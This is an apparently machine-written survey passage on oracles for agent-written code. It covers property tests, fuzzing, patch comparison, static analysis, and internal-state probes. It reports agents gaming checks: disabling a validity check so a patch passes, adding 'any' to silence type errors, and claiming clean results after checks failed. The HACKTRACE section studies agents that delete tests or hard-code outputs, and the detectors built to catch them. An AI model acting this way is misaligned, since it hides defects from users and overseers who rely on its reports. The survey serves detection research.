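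Property-based testing doesn't need a second program. A property is a rule that must hold for every valid input $x$ and the program's output $f(x)$. For this task, one property is that changing an item at an odd position never changes the result. Here it is as a test in Hypothesis, a Python library that generates the inputs:

```python
@given(lists(integers(0, 99), min_size=2), integers(0, 99))
def test_odd_position_is_ignored(values, new):
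    changed = values.copy()
    changed[1] = new
    assert odd_sum(changed) == odd_sum(values)
```

If the numbers are uniformly random, the wrong loop fails on about three in four attempts. On [5, 8, 7, 1], for example, changing the 8 to a 9 raises the loop's answer from 1 to 10, while the correct answer stays at 12. Hypothesis then simplifies the failing input, perhaps to [0, 0] with the second item changed to 1.

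The choice of property matters. Adding an even number to the end of the list should never change the result, but the wrong loop also satisfies this property, so testing it would not reveal the error.

### What each oracle costs

| Oracle | What someone has to supply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | A way to run the program | Wrong answers |
| Second implementation | Another program that does the same job, and rules for valid inputs | Mistakes that both programs share |
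| Property | A rule that every correct answer obeys | Wrong answers that obey the rule |

The crash oracle takes the least effort to use. Compilers can add checks called sanitizers, which stop a program when it misuses memory, and a time limit catches programs that hang.

Comparing code against a second implementation is easy only if one already exists, and even then somebody has to work out which inputs are valid. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a tool that automates much of this comparison. Its developers built it because three of their earlier studies had required substantial manual effort.

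For a new feature, there is usually nothing to compare the program's output with, so some older test generators record what the program does now and treat that as correct. As *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out, this assumes that the code is right. Such tests can catch later changes in behavior, but they can't find a bug in code that an agent has just written.

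### An operating system written by an agent

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) records in unusual detail which oracles exposed an agent's mistakes. Starting from an empty repository, a Claude Code agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system and the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it. Monperrus set the goals but wrote no code. Other agents then searched the full transcript and listed 127 defects, of which 113 were in the product, 12 in the testing tools and 2 in the environment.

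The agent mostly used tests with chosen inputs, so this isn't an experiment on fuzzing, but it shows how much a fuzzer can miss if it checks only for crashes. Forty-five of the 113 product defects produced no error message, only wrong output, a hang, corrupted data or a wrong picture. The compiler read the backspace character as the letter b, so when a test typed `build`, the machine printed `uild`. In the scripting language, adding two whole numbers returned 0, so a loop containing `i = i + 1` never ended. A fuzzer with a time limit could have detected the second bug but not the first. A test that booted the machine, typed commands and compared the printed text with the expected text caught both.

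This table shows what first exposed each of the 113 product defects, including those that did produce an error message:

| What exposed the defect | Defects |
|---|---|
| Building the software | 40 |
| The agent reading its own code | 34 |
| Checks that boot the machine, and a self-compilation check | 18 |
| Small tests of the compiler, assembler and linker | 11 |
| Running a program by hand | 6 |
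| Looking at a screenshot | 4 |

Most of the build failures were impossible to miss, because they occurred when the agent's compiler rejected C code that it didn't support yet. Reading the code worked surprisingly well, but this was partly due to the tests, since the agent was usually investigating a nearby failure at the time.

One bug shows how a test can pass even though the code is wrong. To find an item in an array, a program multiplies the item's index by the size of each item. The agent's tools mistranslated this multiplication, so programs stored items in the wrong places. A test of this feature kept passing because the programs also looked for the items in those wrong places. The bug surfaced only when a program tried to read its command-line arguments, which the Linux kernel had stored in the right places.

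Monperrus concludes that a test in which the same code writes and reads the data checks only that the code is consistent with itself. A common property, that saving a value and loading it again returns the original, has the same weakness. If an agent makes the same mistake about a file format in both the save and load functions, the property still holds for every random input. Loading a file that another program wrote would expose the mistake.

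The agent did use independent references where it could. While the existing build tools were still available, it compared its linker's output with theirs byte for byte. Later it relied on a different check. The existing compiler gcc built a first version of the new tools, which built a second version from the same source code, which built a third. The second and third had to be identical:

$$S_2 = S_3$$

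This check needs no expected answer, but a compiler that makes the same mistake every time could pass it. Booting the finished system provided a separate check. It would also be useful to compile random programs with both the agent's compiler and gcc and compare the results.

The 12 defects in the testing tools show that automated checks can themselves be faulty. One test never ran because the agent had not registered its expected value. Some of the agent's commands printed `IDENTICAL` even after an earlier step had failed. The record covers one session and includes only the defects that somebody found, so we don't know how many remain.

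### Comparing an agent's patch with a correct one

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, used fuzzing to check 11 agents' repairs of security bugs in C and C++ programs. Each of the 213 tasks comes with an input that makes the program crash. Many evaluations accept a patch once that input stops causing a crash, but the researchers tested the patches more thoroughly:

1. They fuzzed each vulnerable program for ten minutes with variations of the crashing input, and for another ten minutes with a broader range of inputs.
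2. They ran every generated input on the vulnerable program and on a correctly repaired version.
3. If an input crashed only the vulnerable program, it must not crash the agent's version.
4. If an input crashed neither, the agent's version must not crash and must produce the same output as the repaired one.

The patch also had to pass the project's own tests. These are the results for the top three agents:

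| Agent | Original input no longer crashes | No crash on related inputs either | Passes all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

For Codex, related crashing inputs rule out patches on 15.5% of the tasks, and the checks on ordinary behavior rule out patches on another 22.5%. Trying more crashing inputs would therefore find fewer than half of the bad patches that passed the original check.

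In one case, a repair turned a crash into a silent error. The compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, packed a function's arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash but did not fix the packing. If the first argument is a list, the program passes the new check, treats that list as the complete set of arguments, and computes an answer from the wrong data.

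Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose proper fix lies away from the crash site, so these failure rates are probably higher than those for ordinary security repairs.

A patch that behaves differently from a correct one isn't always wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined patches by three older agents that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A language model saw each patch beside the developers' fix and tried to write tests that pass on one and fail on the other. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, two patches may return different but acceptable results, or treat inputs differently where the task doesn't specify what should happen.

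One of the wrong patches was for sympy, a Python library for mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, sympy rejected ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. The agent got sympy to accept these points by disabling the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. A generated test then tried a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the agent's version accepted but the developers' version rejected.

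Before a merge, a project usually has only the old code to compare with. For refactoring, which should improve code without changing what it does, the old code is all a fuzzer needs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs. They then ran the old program $C$ and the new one $C'$ on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and required that

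$$C(i) = C'(i) \quad \text{for every input } i$$

Of 3,538 refactorings that ran properly, 933 (26%) changed the program's behavior. The existing tests missed 202 of those, or about 6% of all the refactorings. The models tested are now old. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of changed behavior, at 19%.

When an agent fixes a bug, the new version of the code should behave differently from the old one only where the task calls for it. A fuzzer could list the differences for a reviewer. In the sympy case, the list would include imaginary points that the old version rejected and the new one accepts, but the reviewer would have to spot them among many intended changes.

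### Agents that write property-based tests

An agent can also propose the properties itself. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 do this for 100 Python packages. It read the code and documentation, wrote and ran tests with the Hypothesis library, revised tests whose failures seemed to be false alarms, and reported the remaining failures.

The agent produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. In one package, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks kept returning the first chunk. The agent found this by testing whether the chunks could be recombined into the original dictionary. In another report, the agent objected that `LookupDict`, a class in the `requests` library, didn't behave like a dictionary, but a maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to.

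A newer experiment in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same agent design to ten large programs, including databases and compilers. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 and reported 180 bugs. Developers have confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet decided on the rest. Other people also reported 44 of the confirmed bugs.

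Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a crash-only fuzzer would have missed. However, specialised fuzzers were better at finding crashes in the two compilers. One of these fuzzers, MetaMut, found 23 crashes, while the agent's tests found 4 different ones.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how much checking happens before someone counts them:

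| What the researchers counted | Genuine bugs |
|---|---|
| Failures of the agent's finished tests (Naziri and colleagues) | 9 of 30 sampled |
| Reports from the 80% that a model ranked highest (Maaz and colleagues) | 28 of 50 sampled |
| Reports with the top score (Maaz and colleagues) | 18 of 21 |
| Reports that people had checked before sending them, and developers had then judged (Naziri and colleagues) | 109 of 112 |

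These figures come from different programs and models, so the differences are only a rough guide. But a project that ran such tests on every change, without anyone filtering the results, would probably get figures closer to those in the first row than those in the last.

People wrote most of the code in these experiments, and many of the packages are mature. New code from an agent probably contains more bugs that are easy to find, but it may come with much less documentation. Documentation was the source of 78% of the properties in the experiment by Naziri and colleagues.

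*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries to measure how many of them such tests miss. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% when the prompt asked for property-based tests of the documented behavior, but 39.3% when it asked only for a test that fails, because the model then usually stopped after finding one bug.

In a sample of bugs that the tests missed, the agent had often filtered out the inputs that trigger the bug or drawn numbers from too narrow a range. For example, if a test of the odd-position loop generated only even numbers, it would never expose the bug.

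### When the agent misreads the task

A model that misreads a task can repeat the mistake in the properties it writes, just as it can in its tests. If an agent wrote the odd-position loop because it counts positions from one, it would also expect that changing the first item in the list never changes the result. The wrong loop satisfies this property on every list, so generating more inputs can't expose the error, while a correct program would violate the property.

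*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a real payment software project that tested its code against an imitation of an outside payment service. The same author and model produced both the code and the imitation, and both expected a response format that the real service doesn't use. A single experiment on the service's own test system exposed the mistake.

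Property-based tests can still catch the many bugs that don't come from misreading the task. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude models write small functions from short task descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote property-based tests from the same descriptions without seeing the code. The tests caught 28 of 30 faulty programs. But the tasks were designed to expose missing checks, such as one that rejects a lower limit above the upper one, so this result is little evidence of how well the tests catch misreadings.

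Two of the 15 sets of property tests also rejected correct code because they counted "IIII" as an invalid Roman numeral, although the specification allowed it. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote one ordinary test for each rule in a written specification, the tests caught all 30 faulty programs and didn't reject any of the correct reference solutions. This protection depends on the specification. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught only 6 of the 30.

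Writing a specification twice and comparing the two versions can also help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications for a task were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench, or 22% and 6% when each was written in a different formal language. Comparing them would therefore reveal a disagreement in most of these cases, although shared misreadings may be more common when the task is ambiguous.

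Properties are also short enough for a person to check. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake in `range(1, len(values), 2)`, but the property that the first item never affects the result is much easier to question.

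## Static analysis of agent-written code

Static analysis looks for things that are wrong in almost any program, such as a variable that never gets a value, so unlike a fuzzer it needs no inputs, no oracle and no way to run the program. This makes it practical to run on every change, but it usually has no information about what the code is supposed to do.

### Checking code without running it

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression can hold, such as a number or a piece of text, and reports operations that don't fit. For example, it can report code that uses a value without first checking that the value exists.

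Rule matching compares the code with a list of known bad patterns. Bandit, a security tool for Python, looks for calls such as `eval`, which runs text as code. Semgrep does the same for many languages, with rules that resemble the code they match.

Data-flow analysis follows a value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, turns source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves, then runs queries on it, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes. The example below is a simplified version of a flaw that GitHub Copilot added to a Microsoft project, reported by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*:

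```python
def refresh(request):
    name = request.json["source_name"]   # anyone can send this
    query = f"SELECT * FROM {name}"      # it becomes part of a command
    return db.execute(query)             # the database runs the command
```

The analysis takes three steps:

1. Mark `name` as untrusted, because it comes from a web request.
2. Mark `query` as untrusted, because it contains `name`.
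3. Report a warning, because `query` reaches `db.execute`.

An attacker could send a table name followed by a second command, such as one that deletes the table. An ordinary test would use a real table name and pass. If the function first rejected every name that wasn't on a fixed list, the code would be safe, but an analyser that didn't recognise this check would still report a flaw. An analyser would miss the original flaw if its list of untrusted sources left out web requests.

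The odd-position loop passes all three kinds of check. Every operation gets values of the right type, `range(1, len(values), 2)` is not a dangerous pattern, and no outside data reaches a dangerous call. The loop would be correct if the task were to add the odd values at *odd* positions. The mistake is a mismatch with the task, which isn't in the code, so no general rule about Python code can flag it.

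### Warnings in real repositories

Liu and colleagues ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on 302,579 commits from 6,299 public repositories. Each commit carried a record that Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had helped write it. They analysed the changed files before and after each commit and counted only new warnings on changed lines.

| Type of warning | Warnings | Share of commits that added one |
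|---|---|---|
| Maintainability, such as an unused variable | 432,748 | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 1.7% |

Undefined names, including variables, account for 23,856 of the correctness warnings. In the open-source project firecrawl, Devin added a call that passes `cache=cache` in a function where `cache` doesn't exist. Python raises an error only when that line runs, and the bug remained for 42 days before the maintainer fixed it. A linter could have found it before the merge, so it was silent only because either nobody ran one or nobody acted on its warning.

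The researchers checked 99 of the warnings by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. But nine in ten warnings concern maintainability, so this figure doesn't show how many of the correctness or security warnings are real.

Liu and colleagues had no human code for comparison. Two other projects did, but their results conflict. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the lines added by 8,933 pull requests for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), however, agents' code had 1.14 times as many Semgrep security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones.

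The choice of rules may explain some of the disagreement. One of Kraishan's patterns initially matched ordinary import lines, which inflated its category about 150-fold before it was corrected. The size of a change matters too. Claude Code had the highest rate in Kraishan's data, at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans.

### How many security flaws the warnings cover

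Counting an analyser's warnings doesn't reveal the flaws it misses, so researchers also test analysers on code whose flaws they have found by other means. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers check each of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, an older model, for one particular weakness. The reviewers found it in 39% of the programs.

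| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools agree | 30% | 76% |

At least one of the two tools would flag about 58% of the vulnerable programs (34 + 54 − 30). A Semgrep warning raises the chance that a program is vulnerable only from 39% to 52%.

Recall depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested Semgrep and Bandit on single Python files by three open-weight models. These are the results for working programs by the strongest one, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash:

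| Benchmark | How the researchers judged security | Insecure programs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running program | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | A language model's judgment | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

Many of the flaws in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the text, so the tools miss nearly all of them. Recall is high on RiskyPy because its creators chose tasks whose solutions set off warnings. The tools flagged 89.6% of all working programs there, so a warning is almost no help in identifying the insecure ones. On BaxBench, programs with a warning were slightly less likely than average to be insecure.

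*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports more favourable results for static analysis. A reviewer judged 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine. Different standards may explain part of the gap, since the reviewer checked whether the code fitted the definition of a weakness, whereas BaxBench counts a program as insecure only if an attack succeeds.

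Type checkers can raise even more false alarms in Python, where programmers often leave out type annotations. One advanced checker issued tens of thousands of warnings but found only 34 real type errors, according to *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (2025).

### Errors that contradict the rest of the project

Static analysis is most useful when an error conflicts with something else in the code. For example, an agent may import a package that doesn't exist or read a setting that nobody has defined. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts. For each import, the tool checks the project's list of dependencies and then, if necessary, the public package registry.

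They tested it on 336 changes by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, and it reported 67 problems:

- 29 missing files, data fields or return values
- 18 mismatches between files
- 12 undeclared settings
- 8 packages, functions or other names that the tool couldn't find

Type checkers found two of the 67 problems, and the tests, Bandit and Semgrep found none. This comparison favours the new tool because it counts only problems that tool reported. But it shows that a project can pass its usual checks and still contain errors that a simple lookup would reveal.

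In 43 real repositories written largely by AI, the tool reported 1,152 problems, 474 of them dependency problems. Some of the 1,152 are probably false alarms. The tool treats the name of a Python import as the name of its package, but `import yaml` uses a package called PyYAML. It also flags secret keys that no file in the repository declares, although developers often keep such keys out of the repository on purpose.

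Types can also help repair agents' patches. *PAGENT* (2025) examined patches that had failed on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller SWE-bench task set. It combined static analysis with a language model to infer the correct types, and repaired 29 of 127 patches with type-related errors.

How well static analysis can find an error depends on what evidence the code contains:

| Error | Evidence in the code |
|---|---|
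| Injection | Untrusted data reaches a dangerous call |
| Unchecked value | The type allows the value to be missing |
| Undefined variable or invented package | No definition or registry entry exists |
| Missing login check | Similar parts of the program have one |
| Wrong index, formula or business rule | None, without a specification |

Mothukuri and Parizi tried to detect missing login checks with a tool that compares similar web addresses within a program. If at least 90% of a group required a login, the tool would flag any address in the group that let users change data without logging in. The method treats the existing code as a partial record of what the developers intended. The tool never raised a warning in either set of code, so how well it works is unknown.

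### Giving warnings back to the model

A coding agent can read a warning and try to fix its own code. Lunghi and colleagues tested a simple version of this, without a full agent:

1. Run Semgrep after each line that the model writes.
2. If Semgrep reports a problem, delete the flagged line and everything after it.
3. Add the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and tell the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
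4. Let the model continue, with at most five such interruptions.

They then compared each program with one that the same model had written without warnings. The table counts each type of warning once per program:

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning gone, program works and is now secure | 0.9% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| Program worked before and is now broken | 22.6% | 15.9% | 9.0% |
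| Warning gone, program works but is still insecure | 8.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Warning remains, or the program was already secure | 56.6% | 63.8% | 62.1% |
| Program was already broken | 11.3% | 9.4% | 2.8% |

Only DeepSeek fixed more programs than it broke. The models differed most when a fix required restructuring the code. For warnings about `eval`, DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 programs and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) also finds that repairs work best when the warning points to a specific place and the change is small.

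On RiskyPy, the warnings raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. When the model was asked to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser, 63.5% of its programs were both working and secure, but it used about ten times as many output tokens.

In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, the share of programs that worked and had no analyser warnings rose by 47 percentage points, about four times the gain in programs that worked and were secure. Using the analysers to measure success would therefore have made the improvement look much larger. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) reports large falls in the number of issues after repeated feedback, but it counts only issues found by static analysis, so its results may also overstate the real improvement.

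A false alarm can lead a model to introduce a new error. BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0 so that other machines can reach it, but Semgrep flags this address as risky. In 79 of 83 cases where the original program worked, the models removed the required address, even though they were instructed to put the task first. The changed server could pass a test on the developer's own machine but be unreachable once deployed.

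Feedback works better when an agent can decide that a warning is wrong. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handled 1,000 warnings from the analyser SonarQube in 106 Java projects. The agent first decided whether each warning was genuine, then repaired the code or suppressed the warning. It accepted a change only if the project built, all tests passed, the warning was gone and no new ones appeared. It produced plausible fixes for 96.8% of the warnings and correct fixes for 86.3%, so about one warning in ten got a fix that looked plausible but was wrong.

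### Making a warning disappear

A model can also remove a warning without fixing its cause. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, 6–9% of the warnings disappeared from programs that still worked but remained insecure. This is an upper limit on the share of warnings removed without a fix, because some of those programs may have been insecure for an unrelated reason.

More direct evidence comes from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Labelling a value `any` turns off most type checks on it. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 agent pull requests with 269 human ones, all involving types. Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times. Agents also asserted more often that a value exists, which stops the type checker from warning that it might be missing.

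These counts aren't adjusted for the size of each change, and the agents may have had different tasks. Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it. Still, maintainers can easily search each change for new uses of `any` and ask why they are there.

*AgenticTyper* (2026) handles errors more openly when its agents can't fix them without changing what the program does. The agents suppress each such error with a comment and flag it for human review if it appears to be a real bug.

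A project should also run the analyser itself rather than trust the agent's report. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of agents' work found overstated or unverifiable claims about checks. Some agents reported clean results after a check had explicitly failed.

### Proving that code does what was intended

Formal verification can catch the odd-position loop. Someone writes a specification of the intended result, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. For a list $v$ of length $n$, the specification could be that the function returns the sum of $v_i$ over all positions $0 \le i < n$ where $i$ is even and $v_i$ is odd. The proof has to cover every list, so it can't succeed for the wrong loop, which returns 0 instead of 3 for the list [3]. This is much stronger than a test suite, but the specification takes work to write, and the proof often needs extra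 statements about what is true after each pass through a loop. The specification can also be wrong. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions using Frama-C, a verification tool for C, to check specifications that AI has written. But if an agent misreads the task and writes "where $i$ is odd", the verifier will prove that the wrong loop is correct.

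## The four checks compared on the same changes

A probe's AUC on one benchmark is hard to compare with a static analyser's recall on another, because the models, the tasks and the definition of a bug all differ. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *HACKTRACE*. They scored the same runs of a small coding agent both from its hidden states and from the files it produced, and recorded whether its code passed the tests.

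### Finding shortcuts in 173,561 runs

The agent, Qwen3-8B, worked on programming-contest problems. It had up to three attempts at each problem and received feedback from the tests after each failed attempt. In one version of the experiment it could edit both the tests and its solution, and in the other it could edit only its solution.

The researchers labelled all 173,561 runs for shortcuts, which are ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as deleting a failing test or printing the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 did most of the labelling, and a human reviewer agreed with the labels on 97% of 305 sampled runs.

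The main internal detector gives every token a score based on the hidden states at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The static detector uses 22 features of the finished files, such as how many test cases the agent removed and how many expected outputs appear word for word in the solution. A third detector adds the static score to three internal ones. These are the results on problems that the detectors had not seen in training:

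| Evidence | AUC, all runs | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests | Shortcuts caught at 1% false alarms | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Static features | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% | 1.2 ms |
| Both | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% | 8.4 ms |

The static features were better at finding edited tests, and the internal states were better at finding hard-coded answers. Using both took about 8 ms, a third of the time the model takes to generate one token. The 8 ms excludes the time to run any tests.

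The AUCs compare only runs on the same problem. Jiang and colleagues computed an AUC for each of the 239 test problems that had both shortcuts and honest runs, then averaged them:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{239}\sum_{p=1}^{239} \text{AUC}_p$$

Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising the problems that tend to lead to shortcuts. Some of these problems had a wrong expected value in their tests, so only a shortcut could pass.

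When the agent could run the visible tests but not edit them, the tests did worse than chance at finding shortcuts. Runs with shortcuts passed more often than runs without them, so flagging failing runs would have given an AUC of about 0.26. In this version, 4,385 of the 5,466 shortcuts in the test data passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. These are silent errors in the stricter sense, and a better test suite would have caught all of them.

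The runs that passed the visible tests are the most relevant to silent errors. Among these, with read-only tests, the detector using internal states had an AUC of 0.993 and the one using static features had 0.986. The internal states added little accuracy here, but they were available sooner. The internal detector already had an AUC of 0.92 halfway through the agent's last attempt, whereas the static features require finished files.

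### Why honest mistakes are harder

The prompts encouraged the shortcuts. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and when the tests were read-only, they added that printing the expected outputs would count as success. When the researchers removed this encouragement from the read-only version, the agent took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. When the agent could edit the tests, it still took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs after they removed just the "by any means" phrase. That prompt still gave the agent no goal other than passing the tests.

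Many of the shortcuts were also easy to spot. In the read-only runs examined for vocabulary, 93% of the cheating solutions had a comment naming the shortcut. Deleting a test leaves an obvious difference between two files. GPT-5.4 had a comparison of the old and new tests when it assigned the labels, and the static detector uses features from the same kind of comparison. The results may therefore favour that detector somewhat.

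The bigger problem for predicting silent errors is that an honest mistake counts as a negative example. If the agent wrote the odd-position loop because it misread the task, the correct label would be "no shortcut", and a perfect detector would let it through. Such mistakes were common. In an initial round of labelling, GPT-5.4 judged 41,252 read-only runs that had passed the visible tests:

| Judgment | Runs | Share |
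|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 16,408 | 40% |
| Honest but wrong | 8,354 | 20% |
| Hard-coded or special-cased answers | 16,490 | 40% |

About a third of the honest runs that passed were therefore wrong. The detectors learned to give these wrong runs the same low scores as correct ones. Jiang and colleagues have released the runs, so somebody could train a new detector to separate the 8,354 wrong runs from the 16,408 correct ones. That would be a much better test of an internal check for silent errors.

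The detectors' performance also depends on which shortcuts their training data includes. When the internal detector was trained without examples of test tampering, its AUC for tampering fell from 0.97 to 0.76. On a different set of tasks, with code by another model, it fell to 0.63, although another version of the detector kept an AUC of 0.92. How the two kinds of evidence compared also depended on the model. On runs by Llama 3.1 8B with editable tests, the static features reached an AUC of 0.995 and the internal detector reached 0.920.

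### From an AUC to a number of warnings

Silva and colleagues report the best result for predicting whether an agent's current code passes all the tests, an AUC of 0.83. This figure is probably optimistic because it includes points before the agent's first edit. A team also can't work out from the AUC alone how many warnings it would have to read.

To convert it, suppose that the scores of sound and defective changes both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. Let $d$ be the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value, then

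$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The calculation takes three steps:

1. An AUC of 0.83 corresponds to $d/\sqrt{2} = 0.954$, so $d = 1.35$.
2. To flag only 10% of sound changes, the cutoff must lie 1.28 standard deviations above their average.
3. The average defective change is then 1.35 − 1.28 = 0.07 standard deviations above the cutoff. The share of defective changes above it is $\Phi(0.07)$, or about 53%.

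The normal curve is an assumption, but it fits the data from Jiang and colleagues quite well. With it, their pooled AUCs of 0.995 for the internal detector and 0.981 for the static one imply that the detectors would catch 91% and 73% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The measured figures were 92% and 75%.

With this probe and a 10% false-alarm rate, 1,000 changes would produce these warnings:

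| Defective changes | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 47 | 90 | 37% |
| 45 | 24 | 21 | 96 | 20% |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 98 | 10% |

The middle row uses a defect rate of 4.5%, the share of merged agent pull requests for which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed a fix within 30 days. The true rate is probably higher, since some bugs take longer to find or never get fixed.

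In the last row, a team would read about 109 flagged changes to find 11 defects, compared with about two defects in 109 changes chosen at random. The probe could therefore help a team decide what to review first, but too many of its flags would be false alarms to justify blocking merges automatically. A stricter cutoff with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 13 changes, of which three would be defective.

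The result also depends heavily on the AUC:

| AUC | Defects caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 53% |
| 0.78 | 42% |
| 0.62 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

Silva and colleagues' best probe fell to 0.78 when they moved it to another benchmark. A probe on Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 0.62 when Campos and colleagues compared finished programs for the same problem. At that level, it would catch only twice as many defects as flagging changes at random.

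A team should also compare a probe with information it already has, such as the number of commits in a change, which it can count without access to the model. Most of the signals that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined at merge time barely differed between agent changes that later needed a fix and those that didn't. But within a repository, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

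### When the tests already catch the same defects

These figures assume that the probe is the only check. In practice, a project will run its tests first, and a probe adds value only on defects that the tests miss:

$$\text{new catches} = \text{caught by the probe} - \text{caught by both}$$

Suppose the tests catch 60 of the 100 defects in the first row and reject none of the sound changes. The probe catches 53, but the number of new ones depends on the overlap:

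| Overlap | Caught by both | New catches | False alarms | Share of remaining warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 13 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Tests and probe independent | 32 | 21 | 90 | 19% |
| Large | 48 | 5 | 90 | 5% |

The false alarms stay at 90 in every row because sound changes pass the tests. With a large overlap, a reviewer would read 95 changes to find five defects.

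Real checks can overlap a lot. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test of two static analysers, adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised the share of vulnerable programs caught by only four percentage points. If the two had been independent, the gain would have been about 16 points. The detectors of Jiang and colleagues overlapped much less. The internal detector missed 8% of shortcuts, the static one missed 25%, and the combination missed about 1%.

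A probe and a project's tests could catch many of the same errors, because the probe's training labels usually come from test results. Nobody appears to have measured this overlap, and without that measurement a probe's AUC is weak evidence of its practical value.

### What each check needs and misses

The odd-position loop shows how the checks differ on a single change:

| | Internal check | Tests | Fuzzing | Static analysis |
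|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Model weights and labelled examples | Inputs and expected values | Code that runs, and an oracle | Source code and rules |
| When it can act | While the model writes | When the code runs | When the code runs | After each line, or on finished files |
| Main cost | Collecting and labelling runs; then milliseconds per run | Writing and maintaining expected values | Computing time and finding an oracle | Sorting out false alarms |
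| What it misses | Errors unlike those in its training data | Inputs that nobody chose | Wrong answers that satisfy the oracle | Code that doesn't match the task |
| What the developer gets | A score | An input that fails | An input that fails | A line and a rule |
| Odd-position loop | Unknown | Caught with [5, 8, 7, 1], missed with [3, 3] | Caught with a correct program to compare, missed if only crashes count | Missed |

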